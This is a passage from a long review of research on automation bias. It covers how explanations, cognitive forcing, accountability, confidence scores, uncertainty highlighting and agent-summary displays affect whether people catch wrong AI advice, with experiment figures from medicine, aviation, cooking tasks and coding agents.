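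This perfect fit with the theory is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the experiments were over, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, they counted written rationales for questions about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment but an interactive version as verifiable in another. The classifications would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had rated how easily each explanation could be checked. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

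The theory makes testable predictions. If an AI says which of three exits has the shortest route from the start, Fok and Weld expect that showing its route to that exit won't help, since another exit might be closer. Showing the shortest route to each exit should help. They also expect that highlighting 90% of a route could be enough in the original task, because it would still save people most of the work.

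### What the 2025 review found

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies, including the maze experiments, with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make an AI system more acceptable but often fail to improve people's decisions or reduce automation bias. The review included only journal articles, so it left out the conference papers and preprints where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

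Several studies support the sceptics. In one, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists may have concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. In another study, explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not correct the excessive trust they had formed in the system when it performed well at first.

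Romeo and Conti recommend that explanations balance simplicity and detail, since too much of either can cause problems. When 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with an AI's advice, simplistic explanations did the most harm when the advice was wrong. In an experiment with 1,403 participants on choosing job applicants, complex explanations increased cognitive load and made the advice harder to assess.

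Designers would probably learn more by asking what a person can check with an explanation than how simple it is. A highlighted route through a large maze is very detailed, yet people can follow it easily. "The patient's age was the most important factor" is very simple, but a psychiatrist can't use it to check whether a drug is right for the patient. Shortening an explanation helps if it makes the advice easier to check, but does harm if it leaves out the evidence needed to check it.

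People have responded more favourably to similar cases and to counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. In an experiment with 41 participants screening chemotherapy prescriptions, both increased trust and encouraged people to engage with the explanations, but none of the four kinds of explanation tested significantly improved people's ability to recognise wrong recommendations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of highlighting. People may trust a clear explanation just as much when the AI's answer is wrong, so these ratings don't show whether explanations protect them from following bad advice.

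Romeo and Conti favour an approach that shows users similar cases without giving a recommendation. Sixteen orthopaedists who used it to look for spinal fractures saw earlier cases that supported or contradicted their first assessment. Romeo and Conti say that this encouraged reflection, which is promising, but a doctor can reflect on the cases and still choose the wrong diagnosis.

### Language models, sources and inconsistencies

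A language model's rationale resembles the arguments that Bansal and colleagues wrote for the LSAT questions. It can make a fluent case for a wrong answer, and the reader may have to redo much of the reasoning to find the flaw. It can also include a quotation, a calculation or a link to a source, which earlier explanations lacked, and some of these are quick to check.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model's answers came with sources, people relied less on incorrect answers and more appropriately on correct ones. If people had taken the sources merely as a sign of quality, they should have relied more on every answer. The result therefore fits the theory that explanations work by helping people check, although it doesn't prove that people read the sources.

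The benefit must also depend on the sources. As the researchers point out, junk pages or broken links would presumably not help. A relevant page that doesn't support the model's claim probably wouldn't help either, unless the reader notices that it doesn't. A source makes the evidence easier to find, but someone still has to read it. Even then, the medical students in the e-prescribing experiment often opened the right reference entry and still made the wrong decision.

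*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also identifies inconsistencies as a sign of unreliability that people can notice. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, or contradict itself within one answer. For example, it might recommend a drug in one sentence and say two sentences later that the patient is allergic to it. A reader can spot such a contradiction without looking anything up.

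But an inconsistency shows only that something is wrong, not what it is. The drug may be a bad choice, or the model may have invented the allergy. An answer can also be wrong without being inconsistent, and then the reader gets no warning. If developers make their models' answers more coherent without an equal gain in accuracy, people will lose a useful clue and may become more likely to accept the errors that remain.

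The researchers recommend that developers test whether explanations are fluent and satisfying, and also whether they lead people to rely on answers appropriately. A developer who optimises only for satisfaction may produce explanations that persuade people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Developers can check for this by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation.

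People can also check an AI's advice by questioning it. Two of the five successful results in Fok and Weld's table came from interactive explanations, where people could respond to the AI rather than only read its reasons. Someone might ask a model which sentence of a report supports its diagnosis and read only that sentence. Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations take more time and effort and can reinforce people's biases. A person who already believes the diagnosis may ask only for evidence that supports it.

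### Where no explanation can settle the answer

The best predictor of whether an explanation will help is how much easier it is to check the aid's answer with the explanation than to do the task alone. This depends partly on the person. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but only someone who can read an X-ray can tell whether a highlighted shadow is a sign of pneumonia. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 40 students assessed loans with an AI's help. Giving the students relevant financial knowledge made them less likely to rely on the AI's wrong predictions.

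Psychologists who study group decisions reached a similar conclusion long before people took advice from AI. Fok and Weld cite their work on "demonstrability", which is whether a group member with the right answer can convince the others. The group needs a shared way of reasoning about the problem and enough information to solve it. The other members must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Mathematical puzzles often meet these conditions, unlike questions of taste.

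For many of the decisions on which people want AI advice, an explanation can't show that the prediction is right. Nobody can verify today that a prisoner will commit another crime or that a borrower will default. Two people with identical loan applications may behave differently, so even a perfect account of the evidence would leave the outcome uncertain. An explanation might still reveal a gross mistake, such as a wrong date of birth.

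Over-reliance is also harder to define in these cases. Fok and Weld suggest judging people by whether they followed whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, rather than by the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it makes sense to follow the AI even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. An explanation could help by showing that a case is unlike those the AI usually gets right. That would give the person a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but would not verify it.

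An aid's explanation is often not enough to confirm a diagnosis. A biopsy or a positive culture may settle the question, but in many cases the doctor has to decide which of several diagnoses fits best. The reasons given for one diagnosis can all be true while another fits better. The doctor therefore also needs to see the case for the alternatives, and comparing them may take nearly as long as making the diagnosis unaided.

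Explanations help least when an aid misses something. If an AI wrongly reports a tumour, it can highlight the suspicious area, and a radiologist can look there and disagree. It has nothing to highlight when it misses a tumour. To explain why a scan is clear, the AI would have to account for every part of the image, and the radiologist would have to examine all of it to check. Romeo and Conti cite a series of experiments in which people found it harder to detect an AI's misses than its false alarms.

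## Deciding first, prompts to check, and accountability

Training and explanations are meant to improve what people know when they make a decision. An organisation can instead change the procedure, for example by having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the software's. It can also change the stakes by holding people responsible for the result. Neither change requires people to understand automation bias or the decision aid.

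Deciding first might help where an explanation can't. A radiologist who has already examined a whole scan doesn't need an AI to point out the tumour. But they have also done all the work they would have done without the AI, so it saves them no time.

"Cognitive forcing" means making people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice and argued that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is. If so, even a good explanation won't help until something makes people read it.

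### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers in the United States. For each meal, the workers had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients.

A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and suggested removing another one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could notice that something on the plate was missing from it.

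Some workers had no AI. Others saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence level when the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these arrangements with three kinds of cognitive forcing, in which people either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. Each worker tried two arrangements and answered 12 scored questions with each. In the arrangements with an AI, its advice was wrong on three of the 12.

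| Right ingredient removed | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people accepted it 48% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 64% when they saw the advice immediately. Those with cognitive forcing were also more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient. But they still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI, and their overall accuracy was well below the AI's 75%.

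Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with cognitive forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. This five-point loss on nine questions cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the other three, where the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have reduced over-reliance partly by making people reject more good advice.

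Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing, but probably fewer than 50 people tried each one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers suggest that people who have to wait form their own answer in the meantime, which would make a delay a milder version of answering first. The button might work differently, by avoiding the resistance people sometimes feel towards advice they didn't ask for.

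People rated the system slightly less favourably with cognitive forcing. They rated its complexity at 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 when they saw the advice immediately. They also trusted and liked it slightly less, but not significantly. Across all the AI arrangements, people who trusted the system less did better when its advice was wrong. This may only mean that sceptical people reject more advice.

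Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly benefited people who scored high on it. Their results give this only limited support. When the AI was wrong, high scorers found the right ingredient 29% of the time with forcing and 8% without it, and low scorers improved almost as much, with 26% and 9%. The groups differed more on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement. Only the high scorers improved significantly on that measure, but this doesn't show that forcing helped them more than it helped the low scorers.

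Enjoying thinking did not protect people from bad advice either. When they saw the advice immediately, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking accepted the wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. The low scorers did no better overall, because they made more mistakes of their own.

### Partial explanations

Another kind of cognitive forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues (2025) proposed these partial explanations to reduce over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) connect partial explanations with wider research on getting people to deliberate before they decide.

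A partial explanation has to make an answer easier to check while leaving some of the work to the person. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check. If an AI highlights most of a route through a maze, someone who fills in the gap may discover that no valid path exists, but if it highlights only a few steps, checking the answer may take almost as long as solving the maze. A designer also has to decide what to leave out without knowing where the AI has gone wrong.

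Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved people's reliance on AI. But in 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, because researchers need a first answer to tell whether someone has changed their mind. Much of the over-reliance in recent research has therefore occurred among people who had already made their own decision. This design also makes it hard to tell how much answering first helps, because measuring the effect requires a comparison group who see the advice immediately. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, who may respond differently from professionals.

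### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made that comparison with 48 medically trained participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, accompanied by two kinds of visual display, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

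The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave an answer, then saw the AI's classification and could replay the recording and change their answer. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

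Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block of ten to 58.3% in the last. Participants were less accurate than the AI in the first block and more accurate in the others. But from the second block onwards, their accuracy was below that of the unaided answers from the group that answered first, which did not fall significantly over the experiment. Participants could still classify the sounds, but they abandoned some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's.

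Answering first brought no overall improvement. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so those who answered first ended up agreeing with it about 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other group.

This was the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted, but it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. Although the difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, the 12.5-point gap in the last block is not significant by itself. The published averages and standard deviations give a *t* value of about 1.75, below the 2.01 required. With 24 people in each group, the experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit.

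Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed one.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The claim that the AI was 96% accurate may have led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with it.

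The difference in timing may be partly due to how the researchers measured confidence and trust. Participants rated their confidence after every sound but their trust only after every fifth, and the trust ratings varied much more from person to person, so a fall in trust was harder to detect. Between the first and last blocks, final confidence fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37, both on five-point scales.

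The order of the blocks was also fixed, so participants may have been more tired when the AI performed worst. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the visual display from another recording, as a further sign of malfunction. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's wrong answers. But the people who answered first got the same mismatched material before they saw the advice, and still classified the sounds about as well as in earlier blocks. Neither tiredness nor the mismatch therefore easily explains why their accuracy fell after the advice. The other group gave no initial answers, so the experiment can't show whether tiredness or the mismatch affected their accuracy.

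### Choosing between two answers

Someone who answers first will know when they disagree with the aid, but they still have to decide who is right. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 27 sounds in every 100. Of these, the AI should be correct on about 24 and the doctor on about three, so a doctor who believed the advertised accuracy would be sensible to defer to the AI almost every time.

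If the AI is really right only half the time, the doctor and the AI will disagree about 50 sounds, and the doctor will be right about three-quarters of those. Answering first helps only if the doctor realises that the AI is less reliable than advertised. One clue is the number of disagreements, which for this imaginary doctor would rise from about three in the first block to seven or eight in the last. But a doctor can take frequent disagreement as a sign of their own incompetence, and as Schlicker and colleagues describe the trials, participants were not told which answers were right.

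Experts in other fields also give up correct answers. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, with and without an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. This improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38 they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure made such errors more severe but not more frequent.

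Jovchevski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people used another player's past choices to judge whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate themselves, compared with 44% of people who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

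### Prompts and a second person

A prompt to verify is less demanding than answering first, because people can still look at the advice immediately. Skitka tested such a prompt with 144 students in the flight simulation described earlier. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the automated monitor. She also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems.

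On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither the prompt nor the second person significantly reduced either kind of error. Telling participants that they *must* verify every instruction, rather than that they could, made no significant difference either. Only teaching them about automation bias helped, and it reduced how many wrong instructions they followed but not how many events they missed.

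The prompt appeared only when the monitor gave an instruction, so it couldn't draw attention to an event that the monitor had missed. It also appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't indicate which ones to doubt.

The second person's failure to help is more surprising. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six) and checked independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. A pair would then miss about 0.6 of the six events instead of 1.85. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it could have failed to detect a smaller one, such as half an event.

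Two people sharing a task may not check independently. Skitka cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment she cites, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors on a watching task as they did alone. The co-pilots in her own study also had to do arithmetic and tell the pilot about anything they noticed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion about pairs in a 2000 paper on crews. A companion experiment at NASA, apparently the one Mosier and colleagues published in 2001, found that the bias persisted in two-person crews of pilots. But according to Skitka, it had no comparable group of pilots flying alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

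A second person might help more by giving a separate answer than by watching the same display. Raees and Papangelis include second opinions among the methods with positive results. A second opinion can reveal a disagreement even if the first person had no doubts, although the first person still has to decide whom to believe.

More elaborate prompts are specific to the case. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "Reflection Machines", software that might point out an inconsistency in a patient's data or ask the doctor to consider a less likely diagnosis. Such prompts give people a place to start checking, which the word "Verify" does not. But the prompts have to address the right issue, and people who must respond to them in every case may start to treat them as a formality. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend the approach only for tasks without severe time pressure.

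### What people have to answer for

Accountability gives people a reason to check, but its effect depends on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied this in a 2000 experiment, one of the studies cited for the claim of "little success". According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were accountable only for tracking or not accountable at all.

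This makes sense if tracking and checking compete for attention. Someone who is accountable only for keeping an aircraft on course has good reason to concentrate on that and leave the gauges to the monitor. Similarly, a hospital that judges doctors by how many patients they see may encourage them to accept the software's advice without checking it.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Airline pilots already answer for the safety of their flights, so an experimenter can probably add little to their sense of responsibility.

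Accountability can also increase over-reliance if people have to justify disagreeing with an aid but not agreeing with it. Suppose that a doctor has to accept or reject a recommendation, that either mistake costs *L*, and that writing a justification for a rejection costs *J*. If *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting it costs *qL* on average and rejecting it costs (1 − *q*)*L* + *J*. Rejecting it is therefore worthwhile only if

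*q* > ½ + *J*/(2*L*)

If *L* is 100 units and *J* is 20, the doctor should accept the recommendation unless there is more than a 60% chance that it is wrong. Without the paperwork, the threshold would be 50%. Requiring a justification for either decision would return the threshold to 50% but add more paperwork.

The personal risk of disagreeing may matter more than the paperwork. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Similarly, American doctors who want to depart from NarxCare's recommendations, which assess the risks of prescribing opioids, may worry that the system will mark them as overprescribers. These people may follow advice they can see is wrong to protect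 themselves, which is not automation bias but exposes the patient or defendant to the same mistake.

### Where these remedies have worked

The results do not divide neatly between experts and novices, or between easy and difficult errors.

| Remedy and experiment | Participants and task | Result | Evidence available for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Online workers choosing ingredients | Less over-reliance, but no overall gain | A photograph to compare with the AI's list |
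| Answering first (Schlicker and colleagues) | Doctors and medical students classifying heart sounds | No overall gain, and lower accuracy in the last block | The same recording, which people could replay |
| Prompt or second person (Skitka) | Students in a flight simulation | No detectable reduction in errors | Accurate gauges and a map |
| Accountability for overall performance or accuracy (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) | People monitoring an automated aid | Fewer omission and commission errors | Information that contradicted the aid |
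| Accountability (Mosier and colleagues) | Professional pilots in simulated flights | No significant effect | Cockpit instruments |

Cognitive forcing may have worked better with meals than with heart sounds because the AI's mistakes were visible. Someone who had already chosen the rice, for example, could see that it was missing from the AI's list of ingredients. The doctors and students saw only "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasons to examine. They could replay the recording, but this gave them no new evidence. They were also told that the AI would be right 96% of the time.

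This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Buçinca and colleagues combined the results of three kinds of forcing, while Schlicker and colleagues tested only answering first. Researchers could test whether visible mistakes matter by giving doctors the same advice with or without evidence they can check, and having half of each group answer first.

The unaided students in Skitka's earlier experiment showed that mistakes in the flight simulation were easy to recognise, but people had to look at the gauges and map at the right moment to catch them. Being accountable for the whole task gave people a reason to keep looking, but a prompt attached to the monitor's instructions did not.

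## Displays that make advice easier to check

Skitka prompted people to verify the monitor's instructions, but verifying them took as much work as before. Designers can instead change what an aid shows so that each check takes less effort or people focus on checking the cases most likely to be wrong. The aid can give the relevant facts without a recommendation, show a confidence level for each answer, or mark the doubtful parts of a long answer. Goddard and colleagues had already listed the first two of these among their design remedies.

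### Information without a recommendation

Suppose a patient's kidneys are too weak for the usual dose of a drug. Prescribing software could tell the doctor to halve the dose, or it could show only the latest kidney test beside the safe range of doses. In the second case, the doctor has no recommendation to accept and must read the evidence to decide. If the software has used an old test, they may notice the date.

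Human-factors researchers treat this as a difference in the degree of automation. An aid can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. The degree of automation rises as the aid takes on more of these stages or does more within one. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that names a specific problem has a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, but a lower degree than one that also advises people how to respond.

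A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared people's performance at different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, where 1 means that performance always improved as automation increased and −1 means that it always got worse. While the automation worked, people did better with more of it (0.51). When it failed and they had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34). The difference was largest in the six experiments comparing aids that only analysed information with aids that also chose an action, where the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed.

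The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin. It also applies to complete breakdowns, when people know they have to take over, whereas someone who receives wrong advice first has to notice that it is wrong.

The meta-analysis's measure of situation awareness, or how well people understand what is going on, was closer to automation bias because it included omission and commission errors. Its correlation with the degree of automation was −0.29. More automation reduced awareness in five of 11 experiments, made no difference in four and improved it in two. The analysis recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors a change of display would prevent.

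Most of the experiments used students. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. Their doubt is a reason to test a new display in the hospital or control room that will use it.

Withholding a recommendation also loses the benefit of correct ones, which can be large. In the e-prescribing experiment, students with no alerts missed about 49% of the dangerous medicines. If students responded to alerts as they did in the experiment, they would miss about 12% with alerts that were right 95% of the time and 36% with alerts that were right 60% of the time. To justify replacing the alerts, a display that only supplied information would have to result in fewer misses than the alerts did. Withholding the recommendation therefore makes most sense when the aid is often wrong or when people are already good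 at the task.

### Confidence in each case

An aid can show a confidence score, such as 97% or 60%, beside each recommendation so that people can check only the doubtful cases.

Suppose an AI system has approved 100 prescriptions, ten of them wrongly, and a pharmacist has time to check only ten. In this example, checking a wrongly approved prescription always reveals the error. If the pharmacist picks ten at random, they will find one error on average and miss nine. If six of the errors are among the ten prescriptions with the lowest confidence scores, checking those ten will find six errors and miss four.

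Confidence scores help users spot errors only if the system gives lower scores when it is wrong. If it has learned an out-of-date guideline and applies it with complete confidence, most or all of its errors will have high scores.

| Errors among the ten least confident cases | Errors found by checking those ten | Errors found by ten random checks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
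| 0 | 0 | 1 |

When all the errors have high confidence scores, the pharmacist does worse with the scores than without them. The result is also misleading, because finding no errors in the ten most doubtful cases looks like evidence of an excellent system.

The pharmacist could guard against this by using two of the ten checks on randomly chosen confident cases. If the scores work well, about one more error in every 100 prescriptions will go undetected. But after 5,000 prescriptions, the pharmacist will have made 100 of these spot checks. They should have found about four errors if the scores work as in the top row of the table, and about 11 if all the errors are in confident cases.

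A confidence score can also be accurate on average but useless for choosing what to check. A system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But if it reviews 100 prescriptions, it will be wrong on about ten, and a pharmacist can't use the scores to find them because they are all the same.

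For language models, the scores are more reliable on some types of question than on others. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) tested several ways of predicting which answers are wrong, including entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Entropy worked much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning, so it mainly detected gaps in the model's knowledge. A doctor who relied on such a score might get a warning when the model lacked information about a rare drug, but not when it had all the facts and combined them badly.

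There is less evidence on whether people use the scores well. McGuirl's 2006 experiment is encouraging because people relied on an aid more appropriately when it updated its confidence with each piece of advice. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, workers did better with an AI's answers and confidence levels than alone, but everyone who received the answers also saw the confidence levels, so the experiment can't show what the confidence levels added.

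### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A single score has limited use for a page of text, because the reader can only accept the whole page or recheck all of it. A display could highlight the phrases most likely to be wrong, such as a dose or a date in a summary of a patient's notes. The reader could then look up those details and skim the rest.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in separate stretches of text, recommends highlighting for this reason. It also warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked when it hasn't. Some methods measure uncertainty by generating several answers to the same question and seeing whether they agree. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the method will rate that claim as highly certain and leave it unhighlighted. The reader may then miss it, which is an omission error.

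A display can also highlight too much. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In one example, the system found the false passage but also marked text that was not hallucinated. If much of a page is highlighted, the reader has to recheck almost everything or start ignoring the highlights.

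*HoT* (2025) tested a different kind of highlighting with people judging whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. The highlights marked the facts in the question that supported the answer, not the parts most likely to be wrong. Without highlights, people spent an average of 62 seconds on each answer and correctly judged 79% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones. The highlights made people faster but also more likely to accept an answer.

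*HoT* defends this trade-off by arguing that models are usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time, people's overall accuracy falls only when they lose more than nine points of accuracy on wrong answers for every point they gain on right ones. That trade-off may suit someone checking homework, but it would be a poor one for a pharmacist, because a wrong dose can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. Highlights that mark doubtful text should instead make people more likely to reject answers, so the results for highlights that mark supporting facts may not apply to them.

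### Quick answers and later errors

The display format that works best for immediate decisions may leave people less able to catch later errors. Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on this problem in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

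Spatola's summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was or how long it took to develop. But the finding suggests that a short trial comparing information with recommendations could mislead. An organisation that tries both for a day may find that recommendations are quicker and no less accurate, because the aid has not yet made a serious mistake. To measure their full harm, it would have to give people wrong advice after they had become used to the system.

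People may also lose some of the ability they need to check an answer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who had received AI help gave up more readily and performed worse without it. The study did not test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, but someone who gives up easily on a problem is unlikely to work through it again to check the answer.

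A format that encourages deliberation takes more time and effort, and could add to the load that a better display was meant to reduce. This is a particular problem when the aid produces a long record of its work and the person has to decide how much to read.

### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching websites, editing files and placing an order. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents are very hard for people to supervise. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can review them. It may also ask for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to what they are approving.

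People might approve each step of an agent's work without looking because checking any one step prevents little harm. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the result will be wrong about 18% of the time. Suppose also, as in the earlier examples, that an error causes 100 units of harm and a check exposes 80% of errors. Checking a single step then prevents an average of 0.8 units of harm, while checking the finished result prevents about 14.6. It therefore makes more sense to check the result than to approve every step, provided that the result shows what went wrong.

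Showing people an agent's work often doesn't help them notice its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The answer was wrong in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six of these attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. A plausible total wouldn't reveal this, and only three of the participants noticed.

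The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work for people who had to judge a finished answer. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took longest with the list, averaging 525 seconds compared with about 390 for each of the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a summary of the process can leave out the details that would show it wasn't.

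For their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list to the agent's full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that remained unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

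| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (from 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting two correct answers. They caught no more errors than before, and when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

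The green ticks have the same weakness as confidence scores. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the record wrongly showed it as met. The ticks make that record easier to read but not easier to check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls this problem "substitution", where the system that did the work also supplies the explanation and the evidence that the work is sound.

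Independent checks can also reassure people too much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct, wrong in a way that automatic checks detected, or wrong in a way that they missed. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

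People readily found the errors that made the checks fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors, which the checks didn't catch. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have been spent making the fix. The experiment had no unaided baseline.

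Seeing a check fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came immediately after one with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to help people supervise agents. The paper reports no experiments, and related research supports some of the proposals better than others.

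| Proposal | Nearest experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Answering first brought no overall gain in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with single answers |
| Review related changes together instead of approving each one | Mitchell and colleagues report no test |
| Let software check whatever needs no human judgement | Dissanayake and colleagues found that people missed most of the errors that passed such checks |
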